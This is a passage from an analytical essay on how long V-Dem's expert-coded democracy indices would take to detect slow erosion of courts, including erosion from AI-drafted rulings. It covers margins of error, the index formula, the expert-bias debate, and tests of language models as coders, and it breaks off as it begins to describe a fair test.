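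The correlation of 0.8 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The result also depends on how long the correlation lasts. If it is 0.8 between neighbouring years but fades as years get further apart, detecting the decline by comparing two scores again takes about 15 years. V-Dem publishes the full output of its measurement model, so a specialist could replace the guess with an estimate.

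Counting from the end of 2024, the optimistic figure of seven years makes 2031 the first year whose score would show the decline. V-Dem would publish that score in 2032 if it keeps to its present schedule. The pessimistic figure gives 2041.

By the same arithmetic, a country whose score appears stable may have declined slightly. V-Dem reports that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015 on its Electoral Democracy Index, which covers elections and the freedoms around them. The US interval on that index is 0.69 to 0.79, and the same method gives detection thresholds of 0.14 if errors are independent and 0.06 if they are correlated. If other countries' scores are about as uncertain, some could have fallen by 0.05 over the decade without anyone being able to tell. Even the US fall on this index, from 0.84 to 0.74, exceeds only the lower threshold.

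### Why weaker courts barely move the headline score

So far the whole index has been falling by 0.01 a year. AI used in courts would presumably affect only the part of the index that concerns courts, and the formula dilutes that part. Coppedge and colleagues give it as:

DI = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × H + 0.5 × P^1.585 × H

Here DI is the Liberal Democracy Index, P is the Electoral Democracy Index, and H is the liberal component. The first two terms count elections and liberal protections separately, and the third adds to the score only to the extent that a country has both. V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and perfect liberal protections would score 0.5 overall.

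The liberal component is the plain average of three indices: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. If judicial constraints fall by 0.10 in a country with an electoral score of 0.85, and nothing else changes, the liberal component falls by a third of that, 0.033. Since 0.85^1.585 is about 0.77, the Liberal Democracy Index falls by 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.77, or about 0.64, points for each point lost from the liberal component, which makes the total fall about 0.02.

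A fall of 0.10 in the electoral index would lower the headline score by about 0.10 if the liberal component stood at 0.9. The headline score is therefore about five times as sensitive to elections as to courts.

If only judicial constraints declined, they would have to fall by about 0.32 to move the headline score past the lower threshold of 0.07. With independent errors, the required fall would be about 0.7, a near-total collapse of a strong judiciary. At a decline of 0.01 a year, reaching even the lower threshold would take about 32 years.

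The US case shows the same dilution on a larger scale. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that US legislative constraints lost a third of their value in 2025 and reached their lowest point in over a century. If they had fallen from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, and nothing else had changed, the Liberal Democracy Index would have dropped by only about 0.06. It dropped three times as far because much else fell too. The index formula and the published scores imply that the whole liberal component fell from about 0.89 to 0.74, and that the decline in the electoral index accounts for roughly half of the Liberal Democracy Index's total drop.

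Each of these indices also combines several indicators, which can dilute a decline further. V-Dem (2026) lists five for judicial constraints: the independence of the high court and of lower courts, government compliance with each, and whether the executive respects the constitution. If only the independence of lower courts declined, the other four indicators would limit the fall in the judicial index.

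### Delays, ceilings and revised scores

V-Dem describes its scores as the situation on 31 December, and it has published its yearly update in March since 2020. A change in January 2025 therefore became visible after about fourteen months. (Coppedge and colleagues also say that the yearly data average dated changes over the days of the year. Where that applies, a change that starts in November will hardly affect the year's score.)

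Election questions take longer to show a decline because experts answer them only for years with an election. The 2025 US scores for items such as fraud and intimidation still rest on the 2024 election, and V-Dem notes that this limits how far the electoral index could fall. Staffan Lindberg, the founding director of the V-Dem Institute, said in a V-Dem news item that the US score would fall further if these items also declined at the 2026 midterms. The midterms took place in November, and data on them are due in March 2027.

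A delay of about a year matters little compared with a wait of seven or sixteen years. Ceilings are a more serious problem for the countries with the best institutions. An expert who has given a court the top answer can't record a decline too small to justify the second-best answer. Experts differ on how large that decline must be, so one of five may lower their rating early while the other four still give the top answer.

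Converting scores to a scale from 0 to 1 also compresses differences near the top. V-Dem's model first places a country on an unbounded scale, then converts the result with the bell curve's cumulative distribution, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A drop of half a standard deviation lowers the index from 0.69 to 0.50 for a country that starts at 0.5 on the unbounded scale, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 for one that starts at 2.5. Denmark, Sweden and Norway have the highest Liberal Democracy scores for 2025, so their courts could weaken considerably before the judicial index moved much. V-Dem also publishes unbounded scores for single indicators, which avoid the compression but still miss a decline that no expert's answer reflected.

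Past scores also change. Nord and colleagues explain that V-Dem recalculates its entire dataset every year, which corrects scores in earlier reports. Scores change because experts join and leave, new ratings shift the model's estimates, and experts may revise their past ratings when they find better information. V-Dem therefore advises against comparing index values from different editions, so anyone studying a trend has to take all the years from one edition.

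Revising past ratings is good practice for historians, but it can make the index seem to give earlier warning than it did. Suppose experts learn in 2030 that an appeals tribunal stopped examining cases in 2026, and they lower their ratings from 2026 onward. The 2031 edition would then show a decline starting in 2026 that readers of the 2027 edition could not have seen.

### When does V-Dem count a decline?

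V-Dem also publishes a dataset of episodes, periods when a country moves substantially towards democracy or away from it. In the code behind the dataset, V-Dem's *Get episodes of regime transformation (ERT)*, a decline starts with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year on the Electoral Democracy Index, and it counts as an episode only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends if five years pass without another yearly fall of 0.01, or if the score recovers by 0.03 in a year or by 0.10 more gradually. These thresholds have not changed since at least 2020, when Edgell, Maerz and colleagues listed them in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*. The current release uses the 2026 data.

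A country that lost exactly 0.009 a year would never start an episode, even though after twenty years it would have lost 0.18, nearly twice the total the rule requires. At 0.01 a year, the episode would start at once but not count until the tenth year. Real scores move less evenly, so a decline averaging 0.009 a year would probably include some years with a drop of 0.01 or more, and one of those could start an episode.

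Yearly changes of 0.01 are also well within the margin of error, so the trigger responds to noise as well as to erosion. Requiring a total change of 0.10 screens out most of the noise but delays detection. Users can set their own thresholds with the software in V-Dem's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)*. Lower thresholds would detect slower declines but also produce more false alarms.

Changing the threshold would not help detect a decline in the courts, because the rule uses the electoral index, which has no questions about courts or oversight bodies. A country's judges could lose all their independence without starting an episode, as long as elections, parties and the press were unaffected. The index does cover some of pluralism, through eight indicators of free expression, including the question about the range of perspectives in major outlets. If elections and freedom of association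 stood at 0.9 and the formal requirements were fully met, a fall of 0.10 in the free-expression part would lower the electoral index by about 0.05, half the fall needed for an episode.

### How much of the movement is real?

The calculations above take the margin of error from a single country in a single year. *Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference* (Halkiewicz, 2026) provides a broader check. The paper is about when measurement error spoils a statistical regression. One of its test cases, the link between democracy and economic growth, required an estimate of how much of the movement in V-Dem's indices is signal.

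Halkiewicz took scores for 163 countries from 1960 to 2018 and removed each country's long-run average and each year's worldwide average, which left each country's movements relative to its own past and to the rest of the world. He then used V-Dem's published intervals to estimate how much of this remaining variation was noise. The share that was not noise, which he calls within reliability, was 0.90 for the Electoral Democracy Index, 0.55 for legislative constraints and 0.41 for judicial constraints. On these figures, more than half of the remaining variation in judicial scores is measurement error.

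The gap between the indices exists mostly because the electoral index averages many indicators, so errors in one tend to offset errors in another. The two constraint indices are narrower, so less of their error cancels out. Halkiewicz found that their noise, measured as variance, was three to seven times that of the electoral index.

The low figures may understate reliability. They are calculated as if each year's errors were independent, but Halkiewicz notes that a mistake experts repeat every year about a country does not distort that country's movement over time. By his formula, if errors in any two years correlate at 0.8, as in the optimistic case above, the reliability of judicial constraints rises from 0.41 to about 0.78.

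The high figure probably overstates how reliably an index detects slow erosion. The period from 1960 to 2018 includes coups, revolutions and the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe, which are easy for an index to register. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real change, so it drops when little is changing. A stable democracy might, for example, lose 0.01 a year on the electoral index for ten years. If the yearly error has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is independent between years, only about a quarter of the variation in its scores over that decade would be real.

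### Watching single indicators instead

An experienced V-Dem user would object that nobody has to rely on the headline score. Someone worried about courts can look at the judicial index, or at lower court independence alone. V-Dem did much the same when it explained the US result by naming the indicators that had fallen most. These included legislative investigations of the executive and oversight of the executive by bodies such as ombudsmen. Items on suffrage and freedom of association had changed little or not at all.

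This is good advice, and the figures above allow a rough estimate of how much it helps. If the noise in the judicial index has three to seven times the variance of the noise in the electoral index, its standard deviation is roughly 0.09 to 0.13. With errors correlated at 0.8, a fall in judicial constraints would stand out in the judicial index once it reached 0.11 to 0.16. The same fall would have to reach 0.32 to stand out in the headline score. The judicial index is noisier, but dilution in the headline score hides more of the fall than the extra noise does. A decline of 0.01 a year would still take eleven to sixteen years to detect with the judicial index.

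The main drawback of using even narrower measures is false alarms. V-Dem's judicial and legislative indices contain nine expert-coded indicators in total. At the 95 percent level, each has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a fall that did not happen. If their errors are independent, a single country has about a 20 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a given comparison. Across 179 countries, one round of comparisons would produce about 40 false alarms, mixed in with any real declines. The errors are probably related, though, since the same experts answer several of the questions. False alarms would then affect fewer countries but be more convincing, because several indicators would fall together.

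An analyst tracking nine indicators can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 2.5 percent by raising the threshold. A change must then be about 40 percent larger to trigger an alarm, and a steady decline takes proportionally longer to reach that size. Requiring several indicators to fall together also cuts false alarms, but it would miss erosion confined to one kind of court.

A better option is to choose one or two indicators before looking at the data. With two, the chance of a false alarm is about 5 percent. For AI, the obvious candidates are lower court independence and executive oversight, which come closest to the decisions where officials might defer to AI. The lower court indicator would still miss AI-drafted rulings that do not favour the government.

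## How reliable are the experts who score countries?

V-Dem's margins of error come largely from disagreement among its experts. The more their ratings of a country's courts differ, the wider the margin around the score. If the experts all make the same mistake, the margin stays narrow even though the score is wrong. It therefore matters which mistakes they might share.

### From five opinions to one score

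V-Dem tries to have at least five experts answer every question for every country and year. It groups the questions into surveys on subjects such as the judiciary, the legislature and the media. For the 2026 edition, it recruited an average of 5.1 experts per country for each survey. Coppedge and colleagues report that about 85 percent of experts are academics, while others are professionals such as editors, senior analysts and judges. At least three in five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country they rate. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to a party or to senior officials, keeps its experts' names secret and pays them a small fee. The experts don't consult each other.

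For most questions, the fixed answers are ordered, often from 0 to 4. Experts also rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. V-Dem gives more confident ratings more weight in its starting estimate of the score.

Two experts who know the same facts may still give a court different scores, because they disagree about how bad it has to be to get a 2 instead of a 3. These dividing lines are called thresholds, and V-Dem has two main ways to locate each expert's thresholds.

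Bridge coding, in which an expert rates more than one country, is one way to judge how strict an expert is. Suppose an expert on Chile also rates Peru and gives it lower marks than Peru's own experts do. She is probably strict about Chile too. About 600 experts, or 12 percent, have done bridge coding, for an average of 2.5 countries each.

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented country that contains everything needed to answer a question. Because all the experts read the same facts, differences in their answers show that they apply different standards. Vignettes are optional, and experts who agree to do them usually get them for about a fifth of the questions they have answered.

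Suppose five experts rate the independence of a country's lower courts on a scale where 4 is the best answer. Ana and Ben answer 4, Carla and David answer 3, and Eva answers 2, so the average is 3.2. On the vignettes, Ben tends to rate a point higher than the others and Eva a point lower. Adjusting for this turns Ben's 4 and Eva's 2 into 3s, so only Ana still differs. Over the years, Ana has tended to mark courts up when her colleagues marked them down, which suggests her ratings are unreliable. If her rating counts a quarter as much as each of the others, the score is (0.25 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 4.25, or about 3.06.

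V-Dem does not really add and subtract whole points like this. It estimates the experts' thresholds, their reliability and the country's score all at once, using an item response model. This method comes from educational testing, where it estimates both how able the students are and how hard the questions are from one set of exam answers. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, give the technical account. A simplified version for the top answer is:

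Chance that an expert gives the top answer = Φ(β × z − τ)

Here z is the true quality of the courts, τ is the expert's threshold for the top answer, β is the expert's reliability, and Φ is the bell curve's cumulative distribution, which turns the result into a probability.

Suppose the true quality of a country's courts falls from 1 to 0.5, and two experts each had a 50 percent chance of giving the top answer before the fall. That chance drops to 16 percent for an expert with a reliability of 2, and to 40 percent for one with a reliability of 0.5. A lower answer is therefore 1.7 times as likely as before from the first expert, and 1.2 times as likely from the second. This is why the model gives more weight to a lowered rating when it comes from a reliable expert. The model estimates reliability from patterns of agreement among experts, since nobody knows the true quality of the courts.

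After each yearly update, V-Dem also runs a quality check. An algorithm estimates how plausible each expert's new ratings are, given that expert's earlier ratings and the other experts' new ones. Staff look for people who gave the same answer to every question, changed their past ratings on many questions, or suddenly changed most of their scores for the latest years. V-Dem presumes its experts are right and has thrown out the ratings of fewer than a dozen in ten years.

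V-Dem has also tested whether experts' personal characteristics, such as age, sex, education and views about democracy, predict their ratings. The only consistent pattern is that experts rate their own countries more harshly than foreigners do.

All of these tools rely on differences between experts, so they offer much less protection if all the experts' standards change at once. In 2024, political scientists argued publicly about whether that had happened.

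### Did democracy decline, or did the experts get gloomier?

V-Dem and Freedom House both show a modest decline in the world's average level of democracy since about 2010. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the same decline in facts that take little judgement to record and found hardly any. Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares had if anything shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times and seriously tried to get around it 60 times, with no clear trend. The evidence on press freedom was mixed, as governments jailed more journalists but fewer were murdered. An index combining twelve of these measures was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been.

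One possible explanation is that the experts had changed. Little and Meng calculated that when several V-Dem experts answer the same question, the standard deviation of their answers is typically 20 to 25 percent of the scale, or almost a full point on a scale from 0 to 4. That is a lot of disagreement, but V-Dem's model is designed to handle it. Little and Meng were more worried that the model, which allows one expert to be harsher than another, assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time.

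If experts everywhere read more and more news about democracies in trouble, they may become quicker to see trouble in the countries they rate. In Little and Meng's formal model of this argument, the measured change in democracy equals the real change plus the change in the experts' shared bias. Researchers cannot separate the two using the ratings alone. As suggestive evidence, Little and Meng show that the *New York Times* published many more articles mentioning democratic "backsliding" or "erosion" in the late 2010s than in earlier decades.

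They also considered a rival explanation, that leaders now attack democracy in subtler ways that simple facts don't capture. They doubted this was the full explanation, because leaders who had become better at undermining democracy should be winning more elections.

The most detailed reply is *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, by Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, a group of ten scholars that includes leaders of V-Dem. They argue that the factual measures are worse than the expert ones. Little and Meng's index gives China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, mainly because China's constitution limited presidential terms. Turkey gets its best score for 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng had warned against using the index to rate single countries, but the examples still show how much a fact such as a term limit can leave out. Coding facts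 also requires some judgement. In one well-regarded dataset on elections, two people coding the same case agreed 83 percent of the time on average.

Knutsen and colleagues then ran four tests for growing pessimism among V-Dem's experts:

- **Spread across countries.** General gloom should lower scores nearly everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, the Electoral Democracy Index clearly fell in 32 countries and clearly rose in 11, while more than 100 showed no clear change. Scores for censorship and the repression of civil society fell much more often than those for vote buying.
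- **Revised ratings.** Experts who have become gloomier might go back and lower their old scores. The researchers compared the 2019 and 2023 editions and found that fewer than 1.4 percent of experts had changed their scores on any question, with no general move towards pessimism.
- **Timing.** A bias that affects everyone should make countries' scores move together. Yearly changes have instead become less uniform than they used to be.
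- **Disagreement.** Experts showed no systematic disagreement about whether parties had boycotted an election, which is close to a plain fact. They did disagree systematically about whether elections were free and fair, and more so for recent years.

The tests on countries and timing are good evidence against a bias that affects every country equally, but they would not rule out one that mainly affects the countries in the headlines. The test on revised ratings is weaker than it looks. If experts become stricter this year but leave their old scores alone, they create the false decline that Little and Meng worry about, and the rate of revision stays low.

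Knutsen and colleagues also concede the main technical point, that the model probably couldn't correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at once. As a precaution, V-Dem has since 2020 asked new experts to rate selected years going back to 1900 as well as recent ones. This should give them a longer view, but they are still judging the past from today's perspective.

Other evidence comes from Bright Line Watch, a group that has surveyed political scientists about American democracy since 2017. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues used its surveys to check whether people who volunteer as experts are unusually pessimistic. In mid-2023, 544 political scientists answered questions about V-Dem that the group had designed with Little and Meng. Those whom V-Dem had invited to take part gave higher average ratings than the rest to 12 of 13 countries,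 although the difference was statistically significant for only two. In an earlier survey, experts who tweeted about American democracy at least weekly rated it 66 out of 100, and those who didn't use Twitter rated it 65. Experts consistently rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the general public did.

This is reassuring about who becomes an expert, but it is weaker evidence on whether the whole profession has changed its standards, because it compares one group of political scientists with another. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their surveys began after the period in which Little and Meng suspect the bias first appeared.

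Gorokhovskaia replied to Little and Meng for Freedom House in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*. The average score Freedom House gives countries fell from about 62 out of 100 in 2002 to 2008 to 57.9 in 2022, but its scores for elections barely moved. Most of the decline was in civil liberties, especially freedom of expression. So the two sides largely agree about elections, and part of their dispute is about how much else to count as democracy. Gorokhovskaia also gives an example of a misleading count. Far fewer journalists were murdered in Russia after 2010 than before, even though press freedom there collapsed.

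Freedom House guards against vague impressions by requiring analysts who want to change a score to point to a specific event, a series of events or the "final culmination" of a gradual change. The change must have actually happened, and there must be evidence of its effect.

In the last reply of the exchange, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng observe that nobody disputed their finding that electoral competition had held steady. They welcome the tests for bias, along with one by Weidmann (2023) in *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators*. Weidmann studied whether recent events colour experts' judgements of the past, and found that experts who coded after such events were no more pessimistic than others. But none of the tests directly measured a shared bias that grows over time, so Little and Meng conclude that experts' use of the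 same standards from year to year is still an untested assumption.

That seems right, but nobody has shown that experts' standards drifted, either. Little and Meng calculate that if experts had wrongly marked down ten of the world's 200 or so countries by a fifth of the scale, the global average would fall by only 0.01. A shared bias too small to matter for most purposes could therefore explain a good part of a small global trend. It could not easily explain a change like the US decline in 2025, which was large and concentrated in particular items.

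Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed V-Dem's experts to study pessimism and how it relates to their assessments of backsliding. This addresses the disputed question more directly than a survey of political scientists in general, but a single survey cannot show how strict the same people were ten years earlier.

The philosopher Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, thinks that Little and Meng and V-Dem all have too narrow an idea of objectivity. Little and Meng ask whether the scorers are detached, and V-Dem answers by describing its methods. Crasnow would judge a measure by how well it fits with theory, with what researchers observe and with the uses people make of it. Her model is the history of the thermometer. Scientists began with the unreliable sensation of heat, built crude instruments, and used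 the results to correct both the instruments and their idea of temperature. A measure of democracy could improve in the same way. As she says, her argument does not settle whether democracy is declining or whether V-Dem is right.

Her account is useful for AI, where any first measure will be crude. One weakness is that a theory, a set of observations and a policy can all fit together and still miss the same thing. Scientists needed to compare the early thermometers with other observations to correct them.

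### What could experts see of AI in a court?

Little and Meng could compare expert ratings with election results because a leader who undermines democracy usually wants to stay in power. That comparison is not much help with AI, because courts and ombudsmen could weaken without anyone gaining an advantage at the polls. Ruling parties would then go on losing elections at the usual rate.

Little and Meng also call for more data on events, and researchers have been collecting it. Democratic Erosion (2025), a project that catalogues attacks on democracy and resistance to them, added 17,436 events to its dataset, largely by coding every Freedom House annual report from 2000 to 2023. Its coders now record who was responsible for each event and who was affected. This works well for an event such as a president firing a judge, but badly for a gradual change in how carefully judges check drafts, which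 has no obvious date or person responsible and may never appear in a Freedom House report.

So for AI, much depends on the experts' own judgement. For example, V-Dem's question on lower court independence covers a case in which an AI drafting tool tilts rulings towards the government and judges seldom correct it, but the experts may not notice the tilt.

A law professor can read published rulings, follow appointments and talk to judges, but she usually can't see the draft a judge started from or how long the judge spent on it. If all five experts miss the tilt, they will all answer 4, and V-Dem will publish a high score with a narrow interval. Asking how confident they are won't help much, because someone who has never heard of the problem has no reason to feel unsure. Vignettes won't help either, because they test how experts apply the scale to facts they are given, and here the experts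 don't have the facts.

News coverage can fill this gap, but experts often read the same stories. Suppose a newspaper reveals that one provincial court has been signing drafts that copy the government's arguments. All five experts read the story and lower their ratings for the country's lower courts, although the other courts may be fine. Or suppose the justice ministry announces that AI has cleared the backlog, and all five think better of the courts. In either case, V-Dem's five ratings rest on a single source, and their agreement makes the score look more certain than it is. AI news also crosses borders easily, so experts who rate several countries may apply the same impression to all of them.

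Freedom House's demand for evidence offers some protection against false alarms, but it also delays warnings about real damage. A slow tilt in court rulings involves no single event to record, and by the time an analyst can document its "final culmination" and its effects, the damage has already happened.

Experts might also change their standards together. At first, they might be shocked that a judge would sign a draft from a system that the justice ministry configured. Ten years later, when every court does it, they might consider it ordinary and rate the same conduct more favorably, which could hide a real decline. Publicity about AI could instead make experts stricter about judges who sign drafts unread, including those who have always signed whatever their clerks gave them. Either shift would appear in V-Dem's estimates as a change in the courts.

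V-Dem could check for this fairly easily by giving the same experts the same vignettes every few years. The invented court in a vignette does not change, so if its average rating rises or falls, the experts' standards must have changed. V-Dem already has the vignettes, but it replaces some after each update, and this check would need a fixed set.

Little and Meng point to another method, which the political scientist Christopher Fariss developed for human rights scores. He argued that monitors had become better at finding abuses, so countries looked worse than they would have under earlier standards. His model lets standards change over time and anchors the scale with some facts that the change does not affect. To use this method for AI in courts, somebody would first have to find and collect such facts.

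### Would the first expert to notice be discounted?

Suppose one expert, Carla, does learn about the tilted drafts from a former clerk and lowers her rating from 4 to 3. Her four colleagues have heard nothing and stay at 4.

V-Dem's model treats every rating as an imperfect view of the same thing. Suppose each expert would answer 4 with 90 percent probability if nothing had changed, and with 30 percent probability if the courts had got worse. One lower rating and four 4s would then be about twelve times as likely if nothing had changed (0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.066) as if the courts had got worse (0.7 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.006). It would be sensible to conclude that Carla, who gave the lower rating, is mistaken.

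But Carla's colleagues could not see the change and would have answered 4 whether or not the courts had got worse, so their answers are not evidence either way. Only Carla's rating counts, and it is seven times as likely if the courts have got worse as if they have not (0.7 against 0.1). The five answers therefore suggest that the courts have got worse, whereas they would suggest the opposite if all five experts could have seen the change.

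Knutsen and colleagues explain that the model treats experts as less reliable, and so may give their ratings less weight, if they move in a different direction from other experts. They present this as a protection against pessimism, since a few gloomy experts will not drag a country's score down. But the model uses only the ratings, so it cannot distinguish an expert who has become gloomy from one who has learned something, and it would reduce the influence of both.

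This is an inference from how the model works, not a finding from V-Dem's data. Carla's ratings would probably lose only a little weight at first, because the model estimates her reliability from her whole record rather than a single year. They would lose more if she kept dissenting. If her colleagues later lowered their past ratings too, hers could regain weight, but that wouldn't help anyone who had already relied on the earlier editions.

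The quality checks are less of a threat to her because they are designed to catch large changes across many questions, and a single lower rating is unlikely to trigger them. She might attract attention if she concluded that AI had damaged the courts in general and lowered most of her judicial scores at once. Staff would then look for an explanation, such as a coup, a revolution or a written account of events, and would find little if the change had been quiet. Even then, V-Dem would very likely keep her, because it so rarely removes anyone.

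V-Dem publishes every expert's ratings without names, so a careful analyst could look for people like Carla. Her dissent would also tend to widen the interval around the score. But most changes made by only one expert are presumably noise, and an analyst can't tell from a 3 alone why the expert chose it. Maerz and Weidmann, in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, note that experts give scores without recording the facts behind them, and propose using language models to provide background with references for experts to verify. Experts can already leave comments at the end of each section of a survey. If V-Dem required a sentence of explanation whenever someone lowered a rating, an analyst could distinguish a rating based on a conversation with a clerk from one based on a bad mood.

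### What more experts would fix

More experts would reduce the effect of errors that people make independently, such as misremembering a date, misreading a question or answering carelessly. They would also make a country less likely to get an unusually strict panel by chance.

The table shows how much difference this makes on a scale from 0 to 4. It assumes that experts' independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which is within the range that Little and Meng found. The last column adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which is an invented figure. (V-Dem's corrections for thresholds and reliability should do somewhat better than the simple average used here.)

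| Number of experts | Typical error if all errors are independent | Typical error if experts also share one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Going from five experts to twenty halves the error in a score if the experts' errors are all independent, but reduces it by only about a sixth if they also share an error. V-Dem's published interval would shrink in both cases, because it depends on how much experts disagree, and a shared error doesn't make them disagree. A larger panel could therefore make a wrong score look more trustworthy.

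When experts assess AI in courts, the important errors are probably ones that adding more experts would not fix: they don't see how judges produce their rulings, they rely on the same news story, and they get used to a new practice at the same time. Fifteen more law professors would mostly repeat what the first five could see. A few clerks or tribunal judges would know more, but on a panel with many outsiders they would be in Carla's position. It would be better to survey them separately and ask about things they have seen themselves, such as how often a judge changes a draft before signing it.

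## Can language models score institutions sooner or more consistently?

V-Dem's experts answer its survey once a year, and they may not apply the same standards each time. A language model might score institutions more often and more consistently. Each week, it could read court rulings, audit reports and news articles from every country and answer the same questions under the same instructions. Readers could check any score against the documents behind it. If researchers kept an unchanged copy of the model, it could also score documents from different years by the same standard.

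Scoring institutions with a language model would also be cheap. In September 2026, Denney and DiGiuseppe (*JEV versus LLMs*) paid one or two cents per thousand answers to V-Dem's questions. At that price, asking 53 questions about 171 countries every week would cost less than ten dollars a year. Giving the model documents to read would cost more, but a single round of human coding would probably cost tens of thousands of euros.

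Two studies have compared models' answers with V-Dem's scores. Neither gave the models documents to read, so both tested only what the models had learned about a country in training.

### How closely models match the experts

Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B on the expert-coded indicators behind V-Dem's five main democracy indices. The paper's first version, posted in March 2025, lists these indicators, which include the independence of high and lower courts, executive oversight and the range of media perspectives. Each prompt contained a short introduction, V-Dem's question and answer options, and a request for one country's score in 2023. The published version covers 53 indicators and 171 countries, or 9,063 questions.

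For each country, the researchers correlated the model's 53 answers with V-Dem's scores. The average correlation was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama, so the models distinguished a country's high scores from its low ones fairly well. This may not have required much information about the country, because some indicators probably score higher than others almost everywhere. A model that had learned only this pattern would still get a positive correlation.

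Both models also had a consistent slant. GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.28 points below V-Dem's, on scales that mostly run from 0 to 4, and were lower in about 80 percent of countries. Llama's averaged 0.5 points above V-Dem's and were higher in 97 percent of countries. The slant was very small in countries where V-Dem's experts agreed with each other and larger where they disagreed. Experts agree most about rich democracies such as Denmark and Switzerland. Matching them there is easy if nearly every answer is at or near the top of the scale, and it doesn't show that a model would detect a slight decline in a Danish court.

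Averaging the two models' answers cut the difference from V-Dem's scores to about 0.1 points. This worked because one model's answers were pessimistic and the other's optimistic, which the researchers could tell only by comparing them with V-Dem's scores.

Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the test with three newer models. GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost OpenAI model, and Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model that anyone can download and keep. JEV, from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. V-Dem had scores for 9,041 of the country-indicator pairs. The last row of the table shows the result of copying V-Dem's scores from the year before instead of using a model.

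| Source of the 2023 answers | Average correlation with V-Dem | Average difference from V-Dem, in points | Exact matches, all pairs | Exact matches, pairs whose score changed from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |
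| V-Dem's 2022 scores, copied | not calculated | not calculated | 90% | 0% |

(GPT-4o's correlation is 0.63 here because Denney and DiGiuseppe recalculated it.)

The newer models are only slightly closer to the experts than GPT-4o was. All three are also too pessimistic on average, so averaging their scores would not cancel the bias the way it did for GPT-4o and Llama. But these are not the strongest models of 2026, and they answered without reasoning step by step or looking anything up. A stronger model that searched for evidence might do much better.

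### Why a match is not a warning

V-Dem's score changed between 2022 and 2023 for only 877 of the 9,041 pairs. Copying the 2022 scores therefore gives 90 percent agreement, far more than any model achieved, but detects no changes. High agreement mostly indicates that a coder knows roughly how good each country's institutions are.

The last column looks more relevant, but even a match there may not be a detection. Suppose V-Dem lowers a country's score for lower court independence from 3 to 2, and GPT-4o answers 2. It may have registered the decline, or it may be a pessimistic model that would have answered 2 for the previous year as well. To find out, researchers would have to ask about both years and see whether the answer moved. Both studies asked only about 2023. (Some of the 877 changes may also be tiny ones that happened to push a score across the line between two answers, and no coder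 would find those easy.)

The models may also have seen the experts' scores during training. Weidmann and colleagues used the 2024 edition of V-Dem because it came out after GPT-4o and Llama had finished training. Denney and DiGiuseppe point out that their three newer models lacked this protection. Even for the older models it was incomplete, since earlier editions were already public and most scores don't change from year to year. Still, no model matched more than 54 percent of scores, so none can have memorised the whole dataset. Partial recall is harder to rule out. In another of Denney and DiGiuseppe's tests, JEV ranked European parties from left to right. Its ranking correlated more strongly with the parties' manifestos for parties covered by a well-known expert survey (0.62 on average) than for the rest (0.47). JEV may have memorised some of the survey's results, or it may simply know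 less about the countries the survey left out.

Hindsight is a separate problem. A model trained in 2026 has learned from articles written in 2024 and 2025 about what went wrong in 2023, so its score for 2023 is not the one it would have given at the time, when a warning would have been useful.

Models are not perfectly consistent, either. On several tasks in the study, GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer to an identical request only 95 to 97 percent of the time. If that held for V-Dem's questions, around 260 to 430 of the 9,063 answers would change from one week to the next without any new information. By comparison, the 877 changes a year average about 17 a week. Asking each question many times and averaging the answers would remove much of this noise at little cost.

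Averaging would not help when the model changes. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna would raise the average answer by about 0.19 points, so the world's institutions would appear to have improved. Users may not know that the model has changed, since some developers, such as TypeSafe with JEV, publish no log of changes. Keeping a copy of an open-weight model avoids this problem, but the copy has no information about later events, so users have to give it documents about them.

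Some evidence suggests that models are good at scoring documents. Denney and DiGiuseppe had the same three models place 18 British party manifestos on a left-right scale, sentence by sentence. The results correlated with experts' placements at 0.97 to 0.98 on economic policy and 0.92 to 0.95 on social policy. This accuracy may not carry over to courts, because parties write manifestos to make their positions known, while a court is unlikely to disclose in its annual report that its judges have stopped reading drafts.

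A model's stated confidence is not a reliable margin of error. On the V-Dem questions, GPT-6 Luna gave its chosen answers an average probability of 91 percent, but only 52 percent of them matched V-Dem's. JEV's probabilities were much closer to its rate of agreement with V-Dem, so overconfidence is a fault of particular models and not of the whole approach.

### A fair test

A fair test would check whether a model can predict changes in the experts' scores before anyone has published them. It could work like this:

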